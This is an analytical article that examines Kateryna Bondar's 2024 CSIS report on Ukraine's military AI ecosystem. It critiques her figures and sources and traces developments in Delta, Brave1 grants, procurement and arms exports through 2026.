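# Kateryna Bondar's CSIS Report on Ukraine's Military AI Ecosystem

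## What is the report, and what evidence does it rest on?

In November 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, published *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* by Kateryna Bondar. The report covers how artificial intelligence entered the Ukrainian armed forces, which state bodies promote it, and how much it was used at the front by autumn 2024.

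The war began in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting broke out in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. According to Bondar, the first eight years produced much useful military software and some reconnaissance drones, but practically all the AI came after the invasion.

CSIS was founded in 1962 and calls itself bipartisan and nonprofit. Bondar is a fellow at its Wadhwani AI Center, which CSIS set up with a donation from the foundation of Silicon Valley entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani. The center's director at its launch, Gregory Allen, had come from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CSIS says the center's staff frequently advise American officials. Bondar also wrote her report for American officials, and it ends with recommendations to the US government.

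According to CSIS, Bondar managed projects for the Ukrainian president's National Reforms Council and the Ministry of Finance between 2014 and 2018. She then ran technical assistance projects inside the Ministry of Defence for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and later advised the government on reforms in defence, finance and innovation.

### Four terms

An unmanned system has nobody on board, but it doesn't have to contain any AI. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones (small, cheap drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera). No infantry took part, but people steered the machines remotely.

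A system is AI-enabled when software trained on data performs some of its functions. One example is a long-range drone that navigates by computer vision where jamming has blocked satellite signals.

Bondar uses "semi-autonomous" to describe a system that does everything except confirm the strike. In an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she gave the example of a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying. It could in principle find a target and decide to hit it, but Ukrainian commanders keep a person in a position to stop it because the software still makes too many mistakes.

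Without that person, the drone would be an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. In a later CSIS paper, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield. She also noted that Ukrainian law defines neither "autonomy" nor "autonomous weapons system", and that Ukrainian sources often use these terms for any unmanned platform. A drone they call "autonomous" may therefore be flown manually by a pilot.

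### Questions and findings

Bondar asks what conditions allowed military AI to develop in Ukraine after 2014, and which government institutions are driving its adoption. She arrives at seven findings:

1. AI is in experimental use, mostly in supporting and informational roles, and nowhere runs in a fully autonomous mode on the battlefield.
2. Volunteers and private firms led the early work, and state bodies have since begun to build capacity of their own.
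3. The government concentrates on adopting commercial AI quickly instead of developing it in-house.
4. Ukraine has no long-term strategy for military AI, which Bondar puts down to weak management capacity and political leaders' inexperience of war.
5. Two grassroots efforts from before 2022, software for situational awareness (a shared digital picture of the battlefield) and reconnaissance drones, prepared the ground for six areas of application.
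6. Five circumstances explain why development went so fast.
7. The United States and Ukraine would both gain from working together on AI.

The six areas are autonomy, open-source intelligence and the fight against disinformation, situational awareness and command, demining, training and simulation, and damage assessment. Bondar gives each a sentence or two and leaves the detail to later reports in the series. She thinks autonomy has seen the most significant advances, in navigation without GPS and in swarms. The report doesn't give examples of the others, but *Ukraine AI Industry Map*, a later trade survey by the IT Ukraine Association, has some. It includes a demining drone from UADamage that searches maps of the magnetic field for hazards, and the companies Osavul and LetsData, which automate the analysis of open sources.

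Bondar attributes the growth of Ukraine's military AI to existential need, an active civil society and private sector, the absence of regulation, direct contact between engineers and soldiers, and foreign technology such as Palantir's analytical software and the Starlink satellite network. All five are plausible, but by her own account three of them existed before 2022. Volunteers were building software for the army from 2014, they talked directly to front-line units, and nobody regulated military AI. Yet hardly any military AI appeared in those years. The urgency and the foreign help changed in 2022, so they probably explain more of the timing, while the other three let people act on them. Bondar leaves the general progress of AI off this list, though her follow-up describes Ukrainian engineers adapting open-source computer vision models to small, cheap chips.

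### The civilian sector behind it

Ukraine had a respectable commercial AI industry before the invasion, which Bondar illustrates with three companies. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, bought Looksery in 2015 for $150 million and built its face filters on the technology. Respeecher synthesised a young Luke Skywalker's voice for Disney. Augmented Pixels, which Qualcomm acquired in 2022, made navigation software for drones and AI glasses, and is the only one of the three whose work has an obvious military counterpart.

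Bondar gives national figures of 243 AI companies and more than 307,000 IT and software specialists. The company count comes from a study that the Ministry of Digital Transformation presented with the AI community AI HOUSE and the investment group Roosh. According to Kyiv Post, the same study put the number of AI specialists at 5,200 in January 2024. That is under 2 percent of the IT workforce. *Who is building Ukrainian AI* (2025), published by the ministry's WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, reports that the number had grown to 6,100 by December 2025.

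Bondar balances this with the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights placed Ukraine 60th of 193 countries, although level with the United States on "vision". The obstacles she names are too little computing power, low state spending on research, and the departure of engineers because of the war. WINWIN AI Center of Excellence's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) announced that Ukraine had climbed to 40th of 195 by the 2025 edition. The index measures governments' readiness to use AI in public services, so neither rank is much of a guide to what the army can do.

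### A thousand military AI companies?

Bondar writes in her conclusion that the number of private companies developing military AI rose from "two dozen or so" at the beginning of 2022 to over a thousand in 2024. She does not define what counts as such a company or link to a source, as she does for most of her other figures. She also gives a figure of 243 for AI companies of every kind in Ukraine, so the claim would mean that the country had four times as many military AI developers as AI companies overall.

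Both numbers could be right if they cover different things. A drone maker that installs a targeting module might count as a military AI developer without being an AI company. But the list of 243 was loosely compiled. Kyiv Post pointed out that it included the digital bank Monobank and the alarm maker Ajax Systems as AI start-ups, and that it valued the tutoring company Preply at $440.8 billion, where other sources give millions. There are also too few specialists, since dividing 5,200 among a thousand military firms gives each about five and leaves none for the rest of the economy. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine ranks second among Eastern European countries* reports that only 34 AI firms were founded between 2020 and 2024, so there was no wave of new ones.

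A likelier explanation is that Bondar, or whoever gave her the number, took a count of the whole defence technology sector and applied it to AI. *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry*, by Savchii and Schönborn, counts defence technology companies of every kind, from drone makers to producers of jammers, and puts the total at about 10 in 2022, 500 in 2023, 1,100 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2025. Bondar's figures for 2022 and 2024 are close to these. This is an inference, but it would resolve the contradiction.

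The number of military AI developers in 2024 is therefore unknown, though a few hundred seems more believable than a thousand. Odessa Journal's undated article *From battlefield to algorithms* reports more than 200 companies involved in making AI-enabled drones and more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in active use at the front. Broader counts are also unreliable. Savchii and Schönborn report 500 companies making aerial systems, while KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) reports "at least 150".

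| What the count covers | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies of all kinds | 243 | end of 2023 | Kyiv Post |
| Companies with AI as a core part of the product | over 500 | about 2025 | IT Ukraine Association |
| Companies involved in AI-enabled drones | over 200 | undated | Odessa Journal |
| Companies developing military AI | over 1,000 | 2024 | Bondar |
| Defence technology companies of all kinds | 1,100 | 2024 | Savchii and Schönborn |
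| Defence enterprises | about 900 | about 2025 | IT Ukraine Association |

### Interviews, links and secrets

Much of the report's new information comes from conversations. Bondar attributes claims to "a diverse range of military officials", to "multiple executives" and to unnamed sources in the state arms company. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, though she mentions "dozens" of interviews for the follow-up. The rest comes from public material: laws, government announcements, Ukrainian news sites, company pages, LinkedIn posts and YouTube videos. This public evidence is sometimes thin. For example, Bondar cites a Ministry of Defence centre's job advertisements for machine learning engineers to show that the centre is adding AI to Delta, the army's main situational awareness system.

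The report is least detailed where AI may matter most, because much of the information on government projects is classified. Bondar describes these projects in general terms, without technical specifics. On long-range strikes into Russia, she can report only that officials told CSIS that AI plays "an important role". Readers cannot tell from this whether the software guides the whole flight or corrects the last few hundred metres.

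Bondar's main finding, that AI was experimental and played a supporting role, also depends on what insiders told her, because she offers no count of AI systems in service and no test results. Secrecy could have led her to underestimate AI's role. But people who sell or command new technology usually have reason to exaggerate it, so their accounts deserve some extra weight when they play it down, as they did here. Bondar told Nover that her military contacts laughed at the press coverage: "Come on, we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars." In a March 2026 look at the market, KSE Institute still described AI as mainly human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person makes or can override the decision to strike.

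Her career gives her access to these conversations, but it may also make her less detached. She writes of a "tech-savvy and patriotic workforce", and credits the Army of Drones, a state programme for buying drones and training pilots, with a "transformative impact", though her main evidence for this is the number of operators trained. In all her recommendations, she asks Washington to do more with Ukraine. But she also criticises the Ukrainian state, writing that Dzvin, the army's official rival to Delta, failed because of corruption and bureaucracy, and that the state arms company's plans for AI had come to nothing. Any bias seems to favour the country and its engineers more than its ministries.

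CSIS states that it paid for the report from its general funds and that no direct sponsor contributed. This does not rule out influence from CSIS's donors in general.

### What the map leaves out

The word "ecosystem" in the title suggests companies, volunteers, soldiers and officials. Bondar's diagram of "military AI stakeholders" shows only the official part: the president, the ministries, the intelligence services and bodies below them such as Brave1, the state platform that gives developers grants and testing. Her profiles are organized the same way. She names several Ukrainian companies that made drones before 2022, when by her account the drones carried no AI, but none that has developed military AI since. The only firm in the profiles with an AI project is Helsing, a German company. This is a serious gap in a report whose second finding is that the private sector and volunteers led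 the way.

Some of the official entries have little to do with AI. Under "AI Technology Initiatives", Bondar describes the Security Service's Sea Baby naval drones, which carry explosives, lay mines and fire Grad rockets, but she mentions no AI function. She likewise lists Typhoon, a National Guard unit of special forces veterans who deploy drones, as an "organizational AI initiative", and her Army of Drones entry is about procurement and pilot training. Bondar introduces these profiles as covering "military AI and drones", so the fault is partly in the headings. Sea Baby may belong there, since the IT Ukraine Association credits it and the similar Magura with autonomous navigation and ship recognition, but a trade body's showcase is weak evidence. A reader who took Bondar's list as an inventory of Ukrainian military AI would greatly overestimate how much of it there is.

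### Readers and rivals

General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, included the report in his recommended reading for January 2025, which is why the Air Force's website hosts a copy. In the U.S. Air Force's *CSAF Leadership Library* (2025), he called it a "timely and informative study" that also considers adversaries' approaches to AI. That description overstates its coverage of adversaries, since Bondar makes only a few remarks on Russia. She covers Russia more fully in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

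The March 2025 follow-up, which gives figures on how much AI improves drone strikes, seems to have drawn more attention than the 2024 report. The trade publication Breaking Defense covered it in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), and AI policy papers such as *Embodied AI* (2025) cite it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the 2024 report or publicly challenged its company count.

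Several other surveys cover related subjects. Allvin had earlier recommended Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution not Revolution*, a Center for a New American Security study of drone warfare in Ukraine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CSAF Wants Airmen to Read Up on Drone Warfare*. Bondar also links to it. Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, combined open sources, data analysis and field interviews to draw lessons for NATO. KSE Institute writes for investors and reports monetary totals, while Bondar describes institutions. It counts $6.8 billion of drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in 2025, and explains that such totals are too low because military units buy directly, charities buy for them, and some brigades build their own.

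Bondar's report is still the fullest of these surveys on who does what inside the Ukrainian state. The surveys draw on overlapping circles of people, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than it seems. KSE Institute consulted experts from Brave1. Savchii and Schönborn used only open sources and warn that their data overrepresent firms willing to talk. They took some of their company counts from statements by Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister who launched the Army of Drones and later became minister of defence.

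## How did volunteer software become the basis for military AI?

Bondar traces Ukraine's military AI to software, which did not use AI, that volunteers began writing for the army in 2014. She writes that soldiers adopted these programs because they met the soldiers' own requests, and that their use digitized battlefield information and put it on networks. That information then became "the raw material for training AI models".

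There is good evidence that volunteers built useful software and that the army came to depend on it, but much less that anyone trained AI on data from before 2022. The earliest AI models Bondar describes, in her March 2025 follow-up, were trained on footage that volunteers collected after the full-scale invasion.

### Artillery software on a tablet

Bondar counts 11 situational awareness and battlefield management systems that volunteers introduced between 2014 and 2022. They handled tasks such as fire control, air traffic management and command. The army had not approved them, but most of their functions began as requests from soldiers. She discusses only Delta and Kropyva in detail, so readers cannot tell how many of the others failed despite meeting soldiers' requests.

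Army SOS, a volunteer organisation, developed Kropyva in 2014. An artilleryman enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet or phone, and the program sends them to the nearest available battery with the aiming data already calculated. According to Bondar, this cuts the time between receiving an order and hitting the target by up to tenfold, and 90 to 95 percent of artillery units use Kropyva as their main fire control system. Tenfold is the best case, and she doesn't give the times in minutes. The adoption figure is for 2024, so it can't be used to show how many units had Kropyva before the invasion.

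GisArta, another program for coordinating artillery, became better known abroad than Kropyva because Western newspapers called it "Uber for artillery". But Ukrainian military officials told Bondar that Kropyva is more widely used and more important.

Kropyva is Bondar's best evidence that soldiers adopt software that does what they need, but it only weakly supports the later link to AI. Working out a trajectory takes ordinary calculation, and a list of target coordinates does little to help teach a computer to recognise a tank.

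### Delta and its official rival

The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016 and won a NATO hackathon with it the following year. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence was developing Dzvin, which promised similar capabilities. The armed forces officially introduced Dzvin in 2022, but it was never widely used, and the ministry adopted Delta in 2023. Military officials told Bondar that Delta had become the de facto standard and that Dzvin was "functionally irrelevant".

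Delta and Dzvin were meant for the same job, which makes them the closest thing in the report to a controlled comparison. But Bondar attributes Dzvin's failure to corruption and bureaucracy, so we learn more about what was wrong with the official project than about why soldiers liked Delta.

Soldiers were also slow to adopt Delta. Udinmwen (2026), in *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, reports that it had just 50 users on the eve of the invasion, and that military leaders had once disbanded the team behind it. If that is right, Delta had almost no users after six years of work and a NATO prize. Working closely with soldiers may have made the software good, but the army did not adopt it until the invasion forced it to.

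### Reconnaissance drones before 2022

Bondar names reconnaissance drones as the other foundation. Neither side equipped them with AI before 2022. Ukrainian soldiers usually had to buy their own, often Chinese models made for farming or filming weddings. They lost many, and few people knew how to fly them well. Ukrainian companies concentrated on medium- and long-range drones, such as the Leleka-100 and the Furia, for reconnaissance and correcting artillery fire. UA Dynamics made an early strike drone, the Punisher.

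Bondar argues that growing familiarity with drones set the stage for AI, but she shows only that one came before the other. She also writes that commanders were slow to see the potential of drones and that volunteer organisations did not make buying them a priority before 2022. The mass use of drones after the invasion is a much more direct cause, because it produced more video than people could watch and so gave the army a reason to want software to analyse it.

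### How a sighting reaches the map

Delta runs in the cloud, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024) by NATO's communications agency, NCIA. Delta puts reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors, scouts and allies on one digital map. Aerorozvidka also set up centres in eight cities, each of which gathers information from its own section of the front.

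Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tank. The video goes to VEZHA, the live-streaming part of Delta, where several operators can watch the same feed. When one of them logs the tank, VEZHA links the entry to a point on the map and adds a screenshot and details. A unit commander can then see the tank on a phone or tablet, along with anything other sources have reported nearby.

Zvook, a network of listening stations described in the March 2025 CSIS paper, uses microphones and curved mirrors that concentrate sound. AI software distinguishes the sounds of aircraft, drones and missiles from those of cars, birds and people, then identifies the type of threat. The threat's type, location and direction typically appear in Delta within 12 seconds. Bondar gives a false positive rate of 1.6 percent.

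An informant in occupied territory can send a report through a government app or chatbot. These text reports are harder to place on a map than a video with coordinates. An AI platform called Griselda processes similar material from soldiers' group chats and intercepted Russian conversations. It picks out places, equipment and events and sends them to Delta, and drone operators in the area can then fly over to check. Griselda's founder, who has a commercial interest in the platform, estimates that it removes 99 percent of the human labour.

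### How the Avengers team added AI

The ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 as a group of volunteers. Russian columns were then moving along Ukrainian roads, so the group collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled the vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. When Russian forces retreated from the north, there was little free movement left to film, and the footage and models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which was far more plentiful and could show a tank at any angle, size or resolution.

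According to CSIS, the team dealt with this in several ways:

- **Common labelling rules.** A model learns from frames in which people have already marked and named the objects. The ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and companies helped. The Avengers team wrote rules for them that covered things like resolution, season and metadata. The result was a "universal military data set" that developers can filter into smaller sets.
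- **A separate validation set.** The team tests models on images that are not in the training data, including tanks in other colours, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. Otherwise a model might score well on pictures it had effectively memorised and then fail at the front.
- **Small, specialised models.** The team found that a model trained for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone, was much more accurate than one large model for everything.
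- **Training on protected data.** A vetted drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own product's camera and flight altitude, and train its software inside the platform without exposing sensitive material.

With live video, the AI mainly helps people decide what to watch by ranking feeds with fighting or troop movements above feeds of empty fields. In March 2025, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. The team also ran AI on some recordings afterwards, but only difficult ones, such as high-altitude footage, because the computing was expensive and people could see objects in low-altitude video well enough without it.

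### Where did the training data come from?

The Avengers team got its first training data from roadside cameras in 2022. Bondar doesn't mention any use of older Delta records, and with about 50 users, Delta can't have held many. Other developers didn't use Delta records either. The Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to train its software, and ZIR, which makes targeting modules for drones, trained its model on open-source data.

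Delta later became an important source of data for AI. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced a set of 5 million labelled frames, most of them from Delta, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. So Bondar is right that volunteer software came to supply data for AI, but this happened after the invasion had brought it many users and a large amount of drone video.

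The software from before 2022 probably gave AI a working design and a way to deliver results. Zvook and Griselda would be much less useful if their reports did not appear on a map that soldiers already had open. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim about raw material.

### Donations, gaps and a shrinking lead

In 2024, many volunteer teams still had tiny budgets and relied on donations. Bondar warns that this put their survival in doubt, and that so many separate systems might not work well together. Executives told her that Ukraine's technological lead was shrinking, and that Russian forces, which once took a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, might now take only two or three days. She gives no examples, and companies that want government money have reason to stress the danger. Two or three days could be enough to change tactics or a radio frequency, but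 hardly enough to develop a new weapon.

Bondar returned to these problems in October 2025 in CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*. She interviewed people from the armed forces, the ministry and its procurement agency, and called the reliance on volunteer supply chains "ultimately unsustainable". Without predictable funding, manufacturers could not judge demand or plan production.

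Bondar also reports that the government had given nearly 700 military units their own money to buy equipment, and that a state-supported marketplace listed more than 550 types of unmanned systems. Many of these did not send data to Delta, so their footage might never reach the shared map. Units' freedom to buy their own equipment helped small companies get new drones to the front quickly, but it was also making it harder to see the front as a whole.

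The ministry responded by building its own digital platforms. Army+, an app with more than 800,000 authorised users, replaces paper requests for things like leave and transfers. The army had been producing nearly 20 million such requests a year. The app also includes surveys, and when soldiers complained about secure communication in Delta, the developers improved Delta's chat. This feedback is a more formal version of the direct contact that Bondar credits for the volunteers' success. In July 2025, the procurement agency also began testing an online weapons marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, with 12 brigades. Units choose their drones, and the agency signs the contracts and pays.

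Bondar writes that a channel for soldiers to report faults directly to manufacturers "has not yet been implemented", but in her conclusion she treats it as already working. All her evidence comes from the institutions that run or use these platforms, so the claimed benefits need independent checking.

### Delta in 2026

More than 200,000 troops now use Delta, according to Udinmwen. They logged over 200,000 drone hits in June 2026 (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів*, 2026). Drone units earn points for verified kills (Livingstone, *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, 2026). This gives them a good reason to record every strike and some reason to exaggerate.

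AI now monitors much more of Ukraine's drone video than it did when Bondar wrote. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had earlier reported 12,000 detected targets a week in *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. By August 2026 it was reporting that the software analysed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detected 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. According to the ministry's statement, quoted in InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026), this is 70 percent of the targets in the video the software processes, not of all Russian targets at the front. The statement doesn't explain how the ministry measured this or give a false alarm rate, which is needed to judge the software's accuracy because a system that wrongly flagged many harmless objects could also detect most targets.

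A newer use of AI in Delta is forecasting what the enemy will do, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies*.

### Who may use the data

Bondar had recommended that Ukraine trade access to its combat data, and in 2026 it began to do so through a platform called Avengers Labs. Ukrainian companies can apply, and the ministry vets them before they sign a licence. The first had signed by August. Partner countries can also join, and Britain became the first to gain access, under an agreement of 24 August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies may train models there, but the data must stay inside the platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark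 agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

Antoniuk reports that the first British product will protect a defence facility in Britain against "protestors and hostile actors", and that airports and prisons might use it later. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets.

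Germany has made two separate arrangements with Ukraine. In April 2026, Ukraine promised German partners battlefield data from Delta for training AI. In November, the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent that covers the Delta software but gives Germany no Ukrainian combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The German Army had already tried Delta in drone exercises, according to Safronov's *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System* (2026).

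The two countries still have to agree on the technical and legal terms. Delta's chief technology officer, Serhii Zahriichuk, told Allison that other countries are also waiting and that the first will get Delta in 2027 (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system*). Ukraine plans to share the source code so that partners can add their own features and receive Ukrainian updates. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test the system before relying on it in operations.

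## Who funds, tests and buys military AI in Ukraine?

Volunteers can write software on donations, but a company that wants to equip an army needs someone to pay for a prototype, test it and then order thousands of them. In Ukraine, different parts of the state do these jobs. The Ministry of Digital Transformation funds new developers, the Ministry of Defence approves and buys their products, and several services under different commanders use them in combat.

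The state has given out far more in grants since Bondar's report, but arms makers still receive too few orders. In August 2026 they were using barely half their capacity, and by October a new fast-track export procedure had produced no permits.

### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Transformation, founded in 2019 to put government services online, makes AI policy and has chosen not to regulate military AI. It launched the Army of Drones in July 2022 as a fundraising campaign, and the programme had trained 20,000 operators by the end of 2023. The ministry also supports start-ups, and since 2023 it has managed the Innovations Development Fund, a state fund for young technology companies.

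The Ministry of Defence decides what the army may use. Its Center for Innovation and Defense Technologies, founded in 2021, runs Delta. A second body, the Innovation Development Accelerator, was founded in 2023 and aims to cut the time needed to bring a new weapon into service from more than two years to about 45 days. Bondar doesn't say how long the process takes in practice.

The services that fight with these systems report to different authorities. The Unmanned Systems Forces are a branch of the armed forces, military intelligence belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and the Security Service answers to the president. The National Guard is part of the interior ministry, but its units come under the armed forces during martial law. Military intelligence and the Security Service use AI to sort intelligence data. They also carry out long-range strikes on Russia, which was not their job in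 earlier years.

Bondar contradicts herself about the Unmanned Systems Forces. In her summary, she writes that most new military units, including this one, exist to integrate technology "rather than participating in combat itself". In her profile of the branch, she says it is responsible for everything from frontline engagements to strikes deep inside Russia. The profile is more believable because it is more specific. The branch fights, and it also selects the systems that work and trains other brigades to use them.

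The Ministry of Strategic Industries lagged behind on AI. The state arms company it oversaw had more than 100 enterprises, many of them Soviet-era, and mostly made traditional weapons such as artillery and missiles. A 2024 agreement with Helsing to put AI into Ukrainian drones was probably the only public sign of AI in state-owned production. Even so, the government chose this ministry to write a national programme for AI in industry, farming and health care, which Bondar found unexpected.

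### From prototype to order

Brave1 is the main link between these bodies and the companies. The Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, one of its six founders, reports that Brave1 was presented in Kyiv on 26 April 2023. Bondar wrongly dates the launch to July 2023. The other founders were three more ministries, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council.

Brave1's operations director, Iryna Zabolotna, said in 24 Канал's *Ми вже думаємо про наше майбутнє і про закінчення війни* (2026) that Brave1 comes under the digital ministry but works closely with the Ministry of Defence. She said it has more than 2,500 member companies, with over 5,000 products in development.

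Suppose a start-up has built a drone that navigates by camera instead of satellite. Its path to the front would look roughly like this:

1. The start-up checks that its drone fits the military's priorities. In 2024 the General Staff had 12 priority areas for Brave1, and the deputy commander-in-chief had named alternative navigation as one of the army's needs. By July 2026 the list had grown to 53 priorities in nine fields, according to ZN.ua's *Від екзоскелетів до торпед*.
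2. Defence experts review the drone. If they approve it, the company can ask for military advice, testing and money.
3. The company applies for a grant. The upper limits are 500,000, 2 million, 4 million and 8 million hryvnias, depending on how close the product is to being ready.
4. The drone goes through trials. ZN.ua reports that the 2026 rules provide for tests on a range with grants of up to 4 million hryvnias, and tests in combat with grants of up to 8 million.
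5. The Ministry of Defence approves the finished drone, after which it may buy it and the armed forces may use it. Drone makers can apply online through a programme called Fast Track to Victory.
6. Somebody orders it. The General Staff can name the drone for central purchase, or a military unit can buy it.

Units can look for products on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue that opened in April 2025. According to Janes, they log in through the government's digital portal, and verified military personnel can see sensitive equipment in a separate catalogue through Delta. Buyers must then contact the manufacturer to arrange the purchase. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* indicates that units had ordered 10 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment this way by late December 2025.

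Brave1 can help a company with the first four steps, but a good test result doesn't oblige anyone to place an order. Bondar doesn't say how many grant winners later won contracts, which would be a better measure of the scheme than the number of grants.

### How much of the grant money goes to AI?

By September 2024, Brave1 had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million in total. The average grant was about $22,000, roughly a ninth of the $194,000 maximum. That amount would pay for parts and a few months of work by a small team, but almost certainly not for a production line.

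Two years later, Brave1's total since 2023 had reached 6.2 billion hryvnias, or about $138 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate, in just over 1,000 grants. Dividing one by the other gives an average of more than $130,000, six times the 2024 figure. But the new total includes several kinds of award, which Компьютерное Обозрение lists separately:

| Type of award | Number | Total (hryvnias) | Average (hryvnias) |
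|---|---|---|---|
| Main grant programme | 977 | 2.3 billion | 2.4 million |
| Special grants for missiles and AI | 20 | 145 million | 7.3 million |
| Competitions to build to a set specification | 34 | 3.7 billion | 109 million |
| Grants from an EU programme | 11 | 81 million | 7.4 million |

Thirty-four competition awards account for 60 percent of the money. The main programme, which is the closest match for the grants Bondar described, awards about $52,000 on average. Compared with those grants, the number of awards has roughly tripled and the total money has grown about eightfold. This is a large increase, but the typical start-up's funding has not grown sixfold.

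The totals probably stopped being comparable within months of her report. In spring 2025, Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* gave a two-year total of 2.2 billion hryvnias for over 540 grants. The total could have grown that much since September 2024 only if nearly every new grant had reached the 8 million maximum. More likely, the later total included some of the big competition awards.

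None of these figures measures how much Ukraine spends on military AI. The special grants, the only category whose stated purpose includes AI, make up 2 percent of the total and also cover missiles. The competitions' subjects included autonomy, ballistic missiles and explosives. The main programme's largest groups of grants went to aerial drones (215) and ground robots (199), some of which may contain AI, but surely not all.

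In October 2024, the digital ministry promised to put more weight on AI and electronic warfare when it revised its priorities. An August 2026 call for proposals reflected some of this, covering autonomous drones and missile guidance, according to РБК-Україна's *Міноборони шукає розробників автономних дронів та систем наведення ракет*. But the largest awards are for bigger hardware. In October 2026, Brave1 offered up to 75 million hryvnias for air-to-air missiles and up to 100 million for radars, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони, Мінцифри та Brave1 запускають грантові конкурси на розробку керованих ракет*.

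Private investors also fund Ukrainian defence start-ups. Компьютерное Обозрение reported in December 2025 that about fifty of them had raised more than $105 million in a year. That is twice what the main grant programme has paid out since it began.

### Factories without orders

For most companies, purchases matter far more than grants. In the 2024 budget, the government set aside 58.8 billion hryvnias ($1.4 billion) for drones and 1.5 billion ($36 million) for Brave1. The 2025 budget had 2.9 billion for defence technology grants, nearly double the 2024 amount for Brave1.

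Even $1.4 billion left much of the defence industry's capacity unused. Bondar puts that capacity at around $20 billion a year, while state purchases in 2024 were at most $6 billion. Sources in the state arms company told her that FPV drone output alone exceeded 2 million that year, while the government had contracted for 1 million. In a survey she cites, 38 percent of defence companies had more than half their capacity idle, and 85 percent were considering a move abroad.

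These figures do not fit together well. If the state bought $6 billion of a possible $20 billion and nobody else bought anything, 70 percent of the industry's capacity would be idle. But even if that 38 percent of companies made nothing and every other company were exactly half idle, the average idle share per company would be only 69 percent. The largest companies may have had most of the spare capacity, but it seems more likely that the $20 billion is an optimistic estimate, or that charities and foreign governments bought a good part of the output.

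The relocation figure also calls for some caution. A company can consider moving without committing to it, and the industry was already lobbying for the things that would persuade the firms to stay (exports, more state orders and longer contracts).

The government made drones more profitable to build by raising the maximum profit margin for drone makers from 1 percent to 25 percent. If the margin is a percentage of cost, the most a company could earn on a drone that costs $400 to build rose from $4 to $100. The government also simplified the import of components, and drone makers that join a special tax regime can exempt up to half of their draft-eligible staff from military service. These measures make orders more attractive but don't help companies that have none.

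The problem persisted in August 2026, when factories were running "barely half-loaded", according to *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded*, an opinion piece by Bohdan Miroshnychenko (2026), the editor of the defence publication Oboronka. He writes that makers of complex weapons need contracts of at least 12 to 18 months. The ministry had announced long-term contracts, but he says that they do not work in practice and that manufacturers still spend their own profits on components without knowing whether anyone will buy the finished product.

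### Opening exports, slowly

Foreign customers could fill some of the gap. Ukraine stopped arms exports after the full-scale invasion to supply its own army first. When Bondar wrote the report, a parliamentary working group was studying how to resume exports.

On 1 July 2026 the government adopted a fast-track procedure for export permits. Under the old rules, two ministries and three intelligence and security services had to agree to an application before an interdepartmental commission made the final decision. LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) explains that low-risk applications can now skip the commission. If all five bodies agree and the product is not on a list of critical weapons, the state export control service issues the permit itself. According to Центр журналистских расследований's *Экспорт оружия* (2026), the procedure is for countries that have signed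 a "Drone Deal", an intergovernmental agreement that lets them buy directly from Ukrainian manufacturers.

BlackSeaNews' *Україна вперше з початку війни відкриває експорт зброї* reported that officials expected the fast-track arms export plan to make reviews three times faster. Nothing came out of it for at least three months. Laichter (2026), in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*, reported that the export control service blamed bureaucracy and said the necessary mechanisms did not exist. The commission, which still handles the riskier cases, also stopped work for more than a month in the summer after a change of leadership at the National Security and Defence Council.

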